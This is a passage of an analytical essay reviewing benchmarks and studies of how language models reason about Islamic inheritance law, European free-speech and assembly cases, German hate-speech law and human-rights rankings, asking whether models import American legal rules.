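| 120,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 | No reduction, so the shares exceed the estate |
| 80,000 | 53,333 | 106,667 | A third for the mother, as if there were no sisters |
| 120,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | Sisters treated as residuary heirs |
| 120,000 | 120,000 | 0 | Sisters excluded |
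| 240,000 | 0 | 0 | American law |

The American figures come from section 2-102 of the Uniform Probate Code, the model statute that may also explain the Taiwanese inheritance question. In Maine's version, *§2-102. Share of spouse*, the husband of a woman who leaves a parent but no descendants takes the first $300,000 and three quarters of the rest, so he would take all of an estate of 240,000. In Massachusetts, where the initial amount is $200,000, he would take 230,000 and the mother 10,000.

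"Everything to the husband" is poor evidence of American influence, though, because English law gives the same answer. Doubling the estate to 480,000 would make the American and English results differ. The husband would get 435,000 under the Uniform Probate Code, 480,000 in England and 180,000 under the Sunni rules. An answer of 435,000 would be better evidence of American influence, because few models would arrive at it by accident.

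The row that excludes the sisters is ambiguous for another reason. Excluding them is a mistake in the four Sunni schools but correct in the Ja'fari school, which rejects *'awl* and ranks a mother ahead of sisters. The Sunni schools also disagree among themselves. If a woman dies and is survived by her husband, her mother, four full brothers and three maternal half-brothers, the fixed shares of the husband, mother and half-brothers use up the estate. Hanafi and Hanbali jurists leave the full brothers with nothing. Maliki and Shafi'i jurists let all seven brothers share the half-brothers' third, which reduces the half-brothers' part to a seventh of the estate.

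### Six options and no American one

*QIAS 2025* (Bouchekif, Rashwani et al., 2025) describes a competition with 22,000 multiple-choice questions on inheritance, all in Arabic and each with six options. Nearly half came from fatwas (opinions by religious scholars) on the website IslamWeb. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the fatwas into questions, and four experts in Islamic studies reviewed them. The organisers built the rest with an online inheritance calculator. They gave teams 20,000 questions for training and kept 1,000 for the final test.

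In one sample question, a man leaves 12,000 dirhams, a wife, two daughters and a full brother. The correct division is 1,500 for the wife, 8,000 for the daughters and 2,500 for the brother. One wrong option gives the wife 3,000, the quarter she would receive if there were no children. No option gives her everything, as the Uniform Probate Code would if the daughters were also hers. A model that tended to follow American law would therefore have to choose another option, and its mistake could not be distinguished from mistakes with other causes.

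*QIAS 2025* also contains a question about what a mother inherits when her son dies leaving a wife and two daughters. The options include "nothing", which is the answer under American law, but a model could equally choose it by misapplying the Islamic rules on exclusion.

For *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025), members of the same group put 1,000 of the questions to seven models without training them for the task. These are the percentages of correct answers:

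| Model | Main focus | Beginner | Advanced | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | General | 94.4 | 92.4 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 91.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | General | 86.8 | 61.2 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | General | 57.8 | 39.8 | 48.8 |
| Fanar | Arabic | 60.4 | 35.8 | 48.1 |
| Mistral Saba | Arabic | 58.6 | 30.4 | 44.5 |
| ALLaM 7B | Arabic | 58.0 | 27.8 | 42.9 |

The Arabic-centred models came last, although they should have had an advantage if English training text were pulling models towards Western inheritance rules. *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (AlDahoul, 2025), which describes an entry in the competition, reports a similar result. The open Arabic-centred models scored below 40 per cent, while a vote among o3 and two Gemini models scored 92.7 per cent.

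The Arabic-centred models are small, which complicates the comparison. Fanar matched Llama 3, a far larger model, which might mean that training on Arabic text helped. But Fanar also had a search tool for Islamic sources, which might explain the result just as well.

Training on the subject mattered more than either size or language. The winning team fine-tuned a very small version of Qwen, a general model from China, on classical inheritance texts and the competition's questions, and got 97.2 per cent right.

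### Marking each step

A model can pick the right option for the wrong reason. When experts read the explanations for 40 correct answers, they found errors of comprehension or law in 27.5 per cent of ALLaM's, 32.5 per cent of Fanar's and 47 per cent of Llama's. In one case, Fanar correctly gave a mother a sixth of the estate but said this was because the dead man had children. The question mentioned no children, and her share was reduced because he had siblings.

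Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026) therefore dropped the answer options in *MAWARITH*. They wrote 12,500 cases that a model must solve from the beginning, with separate marks for the heirs, their initial shares, the type of adjustment and the final division. On the 500 test cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 out of 1. None of the other five models scored above 0.44, and two versions of Fanar came last with 0.37 and 0.33.

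Most errors began at the first step, identifying the heirs. Gemini identified all the heirs correctly in 78 per cent of cases, while the other models did so in fewer than a quarter. When Gemini had the right heirs and shares, it chose the wrong adjustment in only one of 373 cases.

These scores are weaker evidence of how models handle cases like the woman with 240,000, because only 39 of the 500 test cases need *'awl*. The marking is also lenient. A share counts as correct if it is within 0.1 of the right one, so a model can give a mother an eighth instead of a sixth and lose no marks. If the final shares are on the same scale, a model that forgot *'awl* in the worked example would lose the marks for the adjustment and for the husband's final share, but its figures for the mother and each sister would be close enough to pass.

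*QIAS 2026* (Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition between 16 teams on the same 500 cases. *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which scored 0.935. The team used a rule-based program to produce about 100,000 solved cases, and gave a small Qwen model the most similar ones before it answered. Without these examples the model scored 0.347, but on a different set of cases, over a third of which required redistribution of a surplus, compared with only 1 per cent in the final test. The runner-up, which scored 0.931, used a language model only to read the question and a conventional program to apply the law.

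GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest of the commercial models, scored 0.84 with instructions alone, below the older Gemini's 0.90. The lower score may reflect differences in wording rather than weaker legal knowledge. *MAWARITH* warns that models often replace the term for a relative with a synonym, which a program comparing exact words will mark as wrong.

### Looking for Western law in the errors

None of these studies reports an answer drawn from Western inheritance law. They describe errors of rule, reading and arithmetic. For *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning*, experts classified the errors of three weak models on 142 questions that all the low-scoring models had missed:

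| Type of error | ALLaM | Fanar | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong legal rule | 38.0% | 47.9% | 44.4% |
| Misread question | 4.2% | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| Simple arithmetic | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Adjusting the shares | 54.2% | 43.7% | 50.7% |

The experts had no category for foreign law, so they would probably have labelled a Western rule "wrong legal rule", which makes borrowing from Western law hard to identify. In one of their examples, a man leaves an only son, his mother and his father's mother. The mother should receive a sixth, but Fanar answered that the son excludes her. American, English and German law would also give the son everything. But Fanar was evidently trying to state Islamic law, since it cited the Quran, though wrongly, and added that a country's own law might divide the estate differently. It may simply have extended to the mother the rule that a son excludes brothers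 and uncles.

The direction of the errors in *MAWARITH* is more informative. American law tends to stop at the closest relatives, so a model that followed it would mostly leave out people who should inherit, especially parents and siblings. Bouchekif and colleagues counted 1,232 such omissions across the five models, but 2,405 errors in which a model gave a share to someone who should get nothing. For example, Llama sometimes included the brothers and uncles of a man who had left a son, although both Islamic and American law would exclude them.

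One important exception is the children of a son who died before his father. The Uniform Probate Code lets them take their father's place, while classical Islamic law excludes them if another son is alive. A model that includes these grandchildren could be following American law, but Egypt and Pakistan have also passed statutes to provide for them. However, most of the wrongly included relatives were more distant than grandchildren.

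Some of the 1,232 wrongly excluded heirs could still come from answers that follow American law. Researchers could find out how many by counting the cases where a model's whole division of the estate matches the Uniform Probate Code, with German law as the third system for comparison.

All these tests also made it easy for a model to stay within Islamic law. The questions are in Arabic and use the traditional terms for heirs, and the *MAWARITH* prompt tells the model to follow the Islamic rules. A model is more likely to apply American law if a woman in Cairo asks in English what her late sister's husband will inherit, without telling it to follow Islamic rules.

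### The right religion but the wrong school

The clearest example in these studies of a model importing a rule involves two Islamic schools of law. When the experts asked Gemini for the Maliki position on an heir whose sex cannot be determined, it gave the Shafi'i position. Both schools belong to the same tradition and write in the same language, so the influence of a dominant Western legal system cannot explain the confusion.

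Some apparent knowledge gaps may be answers that follow a minority school of law. In one case from the *MAWARITH* benchmark, the dead person leaves both parents and four maternal half-sisters. Some models gave the mother a third, and Bouchekif and colleagues marked this as a failure to apply the Quran's rule that siblings reduce the mother's share. In the Ja'fari school, maternal half-siblings do not reduce her share, so a third is correct. Because the benchmark accepts only the majority opinion, its scores don't show whether a model failed to apply the rule or followed a minority school's version.

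### Arabic, English and the law of the state

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested models on religious rulings according to particular Islamic schools, first in Arabic and then in English translation. Every model did worse in Arabic, which surprised the researchers because the questions were originally in Arabic. This is some evidence against the idea that models follow Islamic law less closely in English. However, the rulings did not concern inheritance, and on many questions about worship there is no Western rule for a model to borrow.

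*IslamicLegalBench* (2026) draws on 38 legal works from several schools, but its questions are only in English, while the QIAS and *MAWARITH* questions are only in Arabic. A useful experiment would present the same inheritance cases in both languages, with and without the words "under Islamic law".

Other Arabic benchmarks test national law. *ArabLegalEval* (Hijazi, AlHarbi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, the Arabic-centred Jais and other models on tasks drawn mainly from Saudi legal documents. According to the survey *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote some of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, and others came from answers that government websites give to the public. The benchmark also includes machine translations of tasks from LegalBench, an English-language benchmark built largely on American law. Legal experts checked the translations,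 but these tasks, like the translated bar questions, still test American legal material.

Two later benchmarks avoid this problem. MizanQA consists of questions from Moroccan law exams, and *ALARB* (2025) contains more than 13,000 court cases with the statutes that govern them. After training on the *ALARB* cases, a fairly small model performed about as well as GPT-4o. Neither benchmark was designed to detect American answers.

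In inheritance cases too, courts apply their country's statute where it departs from the classical rules. A model could therefore score full marks on *MAWARITH* and still misinform an orphaned grandchild in Egypt, where the statute differs from those rules on what such grandchildren receive.

### Hindu and customary law

All of these measurements concern Islamic law or the law of Arab states, so they are a poor guide to how models handle other religious or customary law. India's Hindu Succession Act would be fairly easy to test because it is a statute in English. But if the woman with 240,000 were a Hindu who had earned the money herself, her husband would take all of it, just as he would under the Uniform Probate Code, so a researcher would need a different family to tell the two laws apart.

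African customary law is harder to test because its rules vary between communities and many exist mainly in practice. Written accounts may also be out of date. In 2004, for example, South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down the customary rule that favoured the eldest male heir. A model that still gave the old rule would be repeating obsolete local law, while an equal division among the children might reflect the Court's ruling, a Western code or the community's current practice. Researchers would have to ask people in that community, as well as lawyers, before writing the answer key.

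## Speech and assembly under European law

Free-speech cases end in a yes or a no, and American and European courts often give the same answer for different reasons. A borrowed American rule may therefore not be visible in the answer, whereas in Islamic inheritance cases a borrowed rule can show up in the exact fractions. The courts differ most visibly in the questions they ask, so a model that carries American law abroad is likely to produce framing imports here, asking American questions about a European case.

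### Categories and balancing

The First Amendment to the American Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and lists no exceptions. The US Supreme Court has recognized some, mostly categories of speech that the government may punish, such as true threats, defamation, obscenity and incitement. The Constitution protects other speech, and courts apply one of several levels of scrutiny to laws that restrict it. A law aimed at what people say faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. A law that regulates only when, where or how people speak, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, faces an easier test. It must serve a significant interest, go no further than it reasonably needs to, and leave people other ways to communicate.

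The American test for incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. Under it, a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that this test replaced the one from *Schenck v. United States* (1919), under which speech could be punished if it created a "clear and present danger".

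The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty between 46 states. Article 10 of the Convention protects expression and Article 11 protects peaceful assembly. Each sets out the right in its first paragraph and allows restrictions in its second. The Court asks whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference had a basis in law, and whether it pursued one of the legitimate aims listed in the article. It then asks whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society", and this last step decides most cases. The authorities must have had relevant and sufficient reasons, and the measure must be proportionate to its aim.

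The Court also leaves national authorities some latitude, called the margin of appreciation. The margin is narrow for political speech and wider for advertising and some questions of morality. American free-speech law has no general equivalent, because the First Amendment sets the same limits in every state.

The two methods overlap, since strict scrutiny also compares a law's aim with its means. A model's use of a less restrictive alternative test could therefore reflect either European or American law. Requiring imminent lawless action before the state can restrict speech, or distinguishing between levels of scrutiny, is much better evidence of American law.

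### One Holocaust denier in two courts

Suppose a man in Germany writes on a public website that the Holocaust never happened and that Jews invented it for money. He threatens nobody and calls for no violence. A German court convicts him under section 130(3) of the Criminal Code, which punishes public denial of the Holocaust if it is suited to disturbing the public peace.

An American court would first ask whether the post falls into a category of unprotected speech. The post is not incitement, because it does not urge anyone to imminent action, and it does not defame an identifiable person. Being false would not be enough to strip it of protection either. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) quotes a 2012 opinion in which four Supreme Court justices wrote that the Court had "never endorsed the categorical rule" that false statements lack protection. A law against denying the Holocaust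 singles out one view of history, so it would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly fail.

Under the European Court of Human Rights' case law, the conviction is an interference with free expression that has a basis in law and protects the rights of others. The remaining question is whether it was necessary. In *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019), the Court held that a regional politician's conviction for a speech about "the so-called Holocaust" was proportionate. It stressed that states which had experienced the Nazi horrors have a special moral responsibility to distance themselves from them. The man with the website would almost certainly lose as well.

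The European Court of Human Rights sometimes rejects a speech claim without balancing. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), it rejected a Holocaust denier's complaint under Article 17, which stops people from using Convention rights to destroy the rights of others. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 1994 that Holocaust denial is a proven falsehood, which the constitutional right to express opinions does not protect. Both rulings exclude a type of speech from protection, much as American law does with its unprotected categories. A model that says free speech does not cover Holocaust denial may therefore be stating European law correctly. But it would be applying the American *Brandenburg* test if it said that a conviction for posting Holocaust denial violates Article 10 because the post created no danger of imminent violence.

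### Thirteen assembly cases

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse tested whether legal doctrine can restrain a model that drafts judgments, as it is supposed to restrain a judge (*Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, 2026). They tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on 13 European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of assembly, all decided after the two models' training data ended. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, but these models are newer and their training data might include the judgments.

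Each model read the Court's own short summary of a case, decided whether the state had violated Article 11, and gave reasons. In five of the six treatments, it also received some doctrine. Other models then compared its reasons with the Court's on eight criteria, including legal accuracy and use of precedent. Their marks make up most of the quality score, which runs from 0 to 1. These are the averages for all seven model settings:

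| Material added to the case summary | Correct outcome | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 0.64 |
| Outline of Article 11 doctrine | 74.9% | 0.64 |
| Passages from the Court's guide to its case law | 80.2% | 0.68 |
| Linked map of legal tests, questions and precedents | 87.2% | 0.71 |
| Passages and map, side by side | 90.1% | 0.71 |
| Passages and map, merged into a plan for the case | 95.6% | 0.78 |

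The outline made almost no difference, probably because the models already knew the steps. Without retrieved material, they could state general principles but seldom cited the right precedents. *The Judicial Mind of Large Language Models*, an earlier draft by the same researchers, likens using separate passages to how a common-law judge builds a principle from individual cases. The map did better on average, but the experiment compared two ways of searching a guide, not two legal traditions.

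Engel and colleagues emphasise a composite score that rises more steeply, from 0.48 to 0.70. By their definition, this score should equal the quality score when a model retrieves nothing, but their published figures for the two treatments without retrieval are only three quarters of the quality score. This makes the gain from retrieval look larger than it was.

The averages also hide large differences. Claude got all 13 outcomes right with no help, while Gemini 3 Pro got about 5 right with no help and 11 with the merged plan. The passages alone reduced GPT-5's accuracy at high effort from 85 to 54 per cent. With only 13 cases, each one changes a model's score by almost 8 percentage points.

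Some of the improvement may come from leaked answers. The Court's guide dates from 2025, so it could discuss some of the 13 judgments. GPT-5 prepared the merged plans for every model, and some of the judgments may have been published before its training data ends in September 2024. Although instructed not to predict the outcome, it could still have emphasised the points that had proved decisive. Engel and colleagues also don't report the score a model would get by always answering "violation".

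The researchers did not look for American tests, and their design made such tests unlikely to appear. The prompt began "You ARE the European Court of Human Rights", and the Court's summaries can also contain the European questions. In the sample they print, Turkish police used water cannon on demonstrators who had not notified the authorities, and the summary includes the questions of whether the interference was prescribed by law and necessary. An American court would have asked whether the notification rule was neutral towards the demonstrators' message and left them other ways to express it. A model that reasoned this way would have scored lower on method, but the score would not have shown why. The experiment is good evidence that models can often reach Strasbourg's results when told to act as the Strasbourg court, but it does not show which method they would choose if a Turkish demonstrator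 simply asked for advice.

### Printouts for a prisoner

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning more closely in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent Article 10 cases and a list of the precedents the Court had cited in each. One prompt gave no method, another set out the four European steps, and a third used a method the model had extracted from the Court's guide. Three senior law students compared the answers with the judgments.

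| Prompt | Steps present | Thoroughness, out of 5 | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method given | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Four steps written by an expert | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Method taken from the Court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |

GPT-5.4 followed the European steps almost every time, even without being told what they were. It scored 77 per cent on outcomes, but always answering "violation" would have scored the same. The students found its reasoning weakest in the last step, proportionality. More thorough answers were no more likely to be correct.

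The expert's prompt, as printed, reverses the legal test by telling the model to find a violation if the restriction was necessary and no violation if it was not. In the printed example, GPT-5.4 found the restriction unnecessary and correctly concluded that this meant a violation. Either the error is only in the printed version or the model relied on its own knowledge of the law.

That example is *Tergek v. Türkiye* (2025). The wife of a man serving a sentence for membership of a terrorist organisation sent him 61 pages of internet printouts, which he said concerned physiotherapy and a real-estate management course. The prison withheld them because they were printouts, without assessing their content. The Court found no violation. It held that the Turkish authorities had stayed within their margin of appreciation, because checking large volumes of printouts could overwhelm staff, hidden messages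 were a real risk, and prisoners had other ways to obtain publications.

GPT-5.4 predicted a violation under all three prompts, on the grounds that a blanket ban was unjustified and the prison should have examined the individual pages. Two of its three answers do not mention the margin of appreciation, which is the final step in the Court's reasoning.

In a very similar earlier case, *Clement v. California Department of Corrections* (2004), an American federal appeals court struck down a prison's ban on mailed internet printouts. It called the ban an arbitrary way to reduce the volume of mail and saw no evidence that printouts were especially likely to hide coded messages. But a California state court had upheld the same ban three years before.

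GPT-5.4's wrong answer therefore matches a prominent American decision, but this is weak evidence of borrowing, because the Strasbourg court also often requires an individual assessment and the model generally tended to find violations. Its answers on *Tergek* use European concepts throughout and contain no American test. Raina and colleagues did not check the other answers for American tests, and a prompt that names the Court and lists its precedents would make them less likely anyway.

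### Posts that German law punishes

Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who incites hatred against a protected group or calls for violence against it, in a way suited to disturbing the public peace. Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025), in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, asked four now-old models whether the section covered each of 150 invented social media posts. The posts came from the collection introduced in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2022), which split the offence into simple questions so that people without legal training could label posts consistently.

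The legal experts' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.79 out of 1. The best model reached 0.41 when given the relevant law. Models taken through the German legal steps, first the target group and then the conduct, scored no higher than 0.21.

The models may not have been applying section 130. When Ludwig and colleagues named section 120, which concerns freeing prisoners, Command R+'s agreement with the experts was 0.52, compared with 0.32 when they named section 130 and 0.41 when they named section 1000, which does not exist. The model was probably judging how offensive the posts were. The wording of a statute did affect its answers, since its agreement fell almost to zero when the prompt contained the full text of an irrelevant section.

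Ludwig and colleagues also report that Command R+ contradicted itself on 60 per cent of the posts. It said either that a post was both covered by free speech under Article 5(1) of the German constitution and punishable, or that it was neither. The researchers treat both combinations as logically impossible, which comes close to the American view that protected speech is mostly speech the state cannot punish. German courts first decide whether Article 5(1) covers a statement and then whether another law may limit it, so a hateful opinion can be covered and still be a crime. Some of the supposed contradictions may therefore be correct German law, although many readers would take "covered by freedom of speech" to mean "lawful".

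Newer models flag too many posts as punishable, whereas a model that applied the American *Brandenburg* test would flag too few. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, on 868 posts from the same collection. When asked a plain question about section 130(1), the models flagged between 89 and 100 per cent of the posts that human annotators had labelled punishable, but only 28 to 37 per cent of the posts they flagged had that label. Most of the models tested with ordinary prompts even flagged Holocaust denial, which falls under a different paragraph.

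von Cossel blames training text in which offensive posts far outnumber illegal ones. The paper promotes a competing method from a company to which its author belongs, so independent figures would be welcome. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) found that older models were more cautious about calling posts prosecutable and often relied on their earlier training instead of the law in the prompt. Such caution could come from American law, or simply from knowing that criminal offences have strict conditions.

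None of these hate speech studies checked whether models applied American legal tests, and a yes-or-no label would rarely show which test a model had used. Von Cossel discusses a post that calls ethnic Germans an inferior race that deserves to be wiped out. He considers it a call for violence against a protected group, but not punishable under German law, because hostility to the majority is not suited to disturbing the public peace. American law would not punish the post either, because it is unlikely to cause imminent violence. If the post targeted a vulnerable minority instead, it would probably be punishable in Germany but still not in the United States. If a model still labeled that version not punishable, it would be worth asking the model why.

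## Which rights models allow governments to limit

Legal systems differ in how they rank the rights to housing, health care, work and free speech, so a model could carry American priorities into its answers about other countries' law. Most experiments on these rankings test models' opinions rather than their legal advice. The results can show what a model tends to favour, but they are only weak evidence of how it would answer a question about a particular country's law.

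### Two groups of rights

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, contains both civil and political rights, such as a fair trial, free expression and the vote, and economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, social security and an adequate standard of living. Civil and political rights mostly require the government to leave people alone. Economic, social and cultural rights mostly require it to provide something, so a judge who enforces them may have to rule on how the government spends its money.

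The Declaration is not a binding treaty, but in 1966 the UN adopted two covenants that are binding, one for each group of rights. The United States ratified the covenant on civil and political rights in 1992. It signed the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights in 1977 but has never ratified it, and its federal Constitution guarantees neither housing nor health care. South Africa's 1996 Constitution guarantees access to both, and the courts enforce this. In *Government of the Republic of South Africa v Grootboom* (2000), the Constitutional Court found the state's housing programme unreasonable because it made no provision for people in desperate need.

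Suppose several families have built homes on a woman's empty land outside Cape Town, and she asks a chatbot whether a court will evict them. A South African judge must consider all relevant circumstances, which can include whether the families have anywhere else to go. An American judge would mainly ask who has the right to possess the land. The chatbot's answer would be a value import if it mentioned the families' situation but gave it almost no weight against her ownership.

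### 144 measures by an unnamed government

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 144 scenarios in which a government limits one right while protecting another. GPT-4.1 wrote six scenarios for each of Articles 4 to 27 of the Declaration. Three of the six describe a mild measure and three a severe one, set in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. In one mild scenario, everyone who finishes their education must do three months of community work for a modest stipend. In a severe one, the government responds to unrest by cancelling all leave and imposing overtime indefinitely. Google Translate turned the scenarios into seven other languages.

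Each model wrote one paragraph on whether the action was acceptable and why. GPT-4.1 scored each paragraph from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement). The models accepted mild measures more readily than severe ones, which is consistent with a proportionality test. They also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political rights.

Samway and colleagues report that this second difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but they show its size only in a chart. The comparison is also based on fewer rights than readers might assume from the number of scenarios, because the economic, social and cultural group has only six articles.

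The measures may not be equally harsh in the two groups, since it is easier to invent a mild limit on leisure than a mild form of torture. Samway and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the severity of each scenario. It rated 70 of the 72 severe scenarios as severe, but only 29 of the 72 mild ones as mild. The researchers do not break these ratings down by group. If the mild limits on civil and political rights were often harsher than intended, that could explain part of the gap.

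### Whose ranking this resembles

Property, freedom of movement and education were the three rights the models limited most readily. The models most strongly protected freedom from torture, the presumption of innocence and recognition as a person before the law. Samway and colleagues classify property and movement as civil and political rights, so the ranking does not divide neatly between their groups. If the models had learned the ranking from American law, they should have protected property strongly, because the American Constitution forbids the government to take it without just compensation. Free expression was also not among the three most protected rights, although American courts protect it unusually strongly.

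Education fits the American explanation better. The US Supreme Court held in 1973 that education is not a fundamental right under the federal Constitution, while a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects it.

Overall, the order looks more like international law. The covenant on civil and political rights forbids governments to suspend the right to recognition before the law or the ban on torture, even in an emergency. It expressly permits some limits on freedom of movement, and neither it nor the covenant on economic and social rights contains a general right to property. Many countries besides the United States give economic and social rights a weaker legal position. The Irish and Indian constitutions, for example, contain principles of social policy that courts cannot enforce. A model could have learned a preference for civil and political rights from legal writing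 in any of these places.

The models' acceptance of severe measures was lowest in normal times, higher during civil unrest and highest after natural disasters. This pattern also seems closer to human rights treaties than to American law. Both the covenant and the European Convention let governments suspend some rights in a public emergency, while the American Constitution has no general clause of this kind. However, people who have never read a treaty might also tolerate more restrictions after a disaster.

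A short instruction can override whatever ranking the models have. Samway and colleagues told them to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average scores under these two personas differed by 3.10 points, out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B was one of the strictest models without a persona, but approved of almost everything as a defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4's average stayed at 2.4 in English, but its answers shifted much more in other languages. The instructions that a company adds to its chatbot could therefore matter more than any ranking the model learned in training.

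### The same measures in Chinese

The models endorsed limits on rights more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 Turbo varied most, from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. Samway and colleagues repeated the experiment in four languages with scenarios based on 14 articles of the European Convention. These are the average scores for six of the models and for all 11:

| Model | English | Romanian | Russian | Chinese |
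|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.55 |
| GPT-4o | 2.82 | 2.87 | 3.07 | 3.18 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.35 | 3.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 3.27 | 3.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.45 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.85 | 3.35 | 3.49 | 4.32 |
| All 11 models | 2.85 | 3.00 | 3.07 | 3.39 |

Every model was more accepting of limits on rights in Chinese than in English. The average gap is 0.54 points, or 0.45 without GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already obsolete. The balance between rights and government power therefore varies with the language, which it wouldn't if models had simply absorbed an American one. But these averages only measure how much restriction a model accepts, so a model could still rank the rights in the same order in every language.

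Part of the gap may come from poor translation. One of the printed scenarios describes a hurricane that has left much of the country "without power". The Chinese version uses *quanli*, which means authority, not electricity. Much of the country therefore seems to have lost its government, which makes strict measures sound more reasonable. Samway and colleagues checked the translations by translating them back into English, but this would probably miss the error because *quanli* comes back as "power". In the Romanian version of the same scenario, surveillance causes crime instead of deterring it.

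The models may also have taken questions in Chinese to be about the Chinese government, much as they assumed Chinese law in Wang and Suresh's experiment. Other research gives mixed evidence on whether answers in a language follow the views of its speakers. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages for, against and neutral on 14 political topics in 16 languages. They then measured where each neutral passage fell between the same model's passages for and against. Only 12 per cent of the total variation was systematic, and the rest came from differences between the prompts within each language and topic. Language accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12 per cent. But most of the language effect depended on the topic, and it matched speakers' values, as recorded in the World Values Survey, no better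 than chance.

On the narrower subject of Russia, models' answers in a language did track the opinions of people in countries where it is spoken. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models' answers with public opinion in those countries and finds a correlation of 0.55 to 0.59.

### Four students

To compare the models with people, Samway and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate 20 of the English scenarios. Their average score was 2.86, but individual averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60, and two students gave the same scenario the same score only 21 per cent of the time.

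When the models chose a number from 1 to 5, none differed significantly from the students, but in the free answers, nine did. Eight were more willing than the students to accept limits on rights, and Claude Sonnet 4 was less willing. Samway and colleagues conclude that a model can appear to match people well in one format but not in the other.

The size of the differences hardly changed, though. On average, the models scored 0.22 points above the students when choosing a number and 0.29 points above them in free answers. Mistral Medium 3 was closer to the students in its free answers than in its numerical choices, but only the free-answer difference was significant, probably because the researchers collected five free answers to each scenario, which made those averages more precise.

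Ratings from four students can't show whether people in general rank the two groups of rights as the models do. Asking South African and American judges to rate the same scenarios would be more useful. If both groups of judges protected torture victims more than property owners, the models' ranking would be weak evidence of American influence.

### American opinion and Western opinion

The idea that models share American opinions owes much to GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put the questions to one Anthropic model and compared the probability it gave each option with the share of people in each country who had chosen that option. The model's answers were most similar to opinion in the United States,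 Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

One question, which asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, comes close to a choice between political and economic rights. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41.2 per cent of Americans and 83.1 per cent of Russians chose it. The model was closer to the Americans than to the Russians but far more one-sided than either, so a model can resemble American opinion more than any other country's and still misrepresent it badly.

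Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, repeated the comparison across 66 countries and regions with later models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models again matched opinion best in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile, and worst in Egypt and Myanmar. DeepSeek-R1 was not especially close to Chinese opinion. Unlike Durmus and colleagues, they found that asking in the local language improved the match in more than 82 per cent of 240 comparisons.

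Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) got a result closer to the original one in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, which tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models in seven languages. Changing the language altered the answers, but moved them slightly further from local opinion in three of the four models.

The studies may disagree because they gave the models different tasks. Wedgwood and colleagues had the models choose an answer, while Liu, Kaneko and Chu had them estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. A model can estimate Chinese opinion accurately without answering as Chinese people would. In a later experiment, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026, *Speak vs. Know*) told three models to simulate respondents from a particular country. On 37 per cent of the questions, the option the model was most likely to choose was not the one it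 estimated to be most popular.

Estimated percentages can also produce strange matches. Mongolia was the second closest match to one model's estimates among the 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion is spread almost evenly across the options, so any model that gives fairly even percentages will resemble it.

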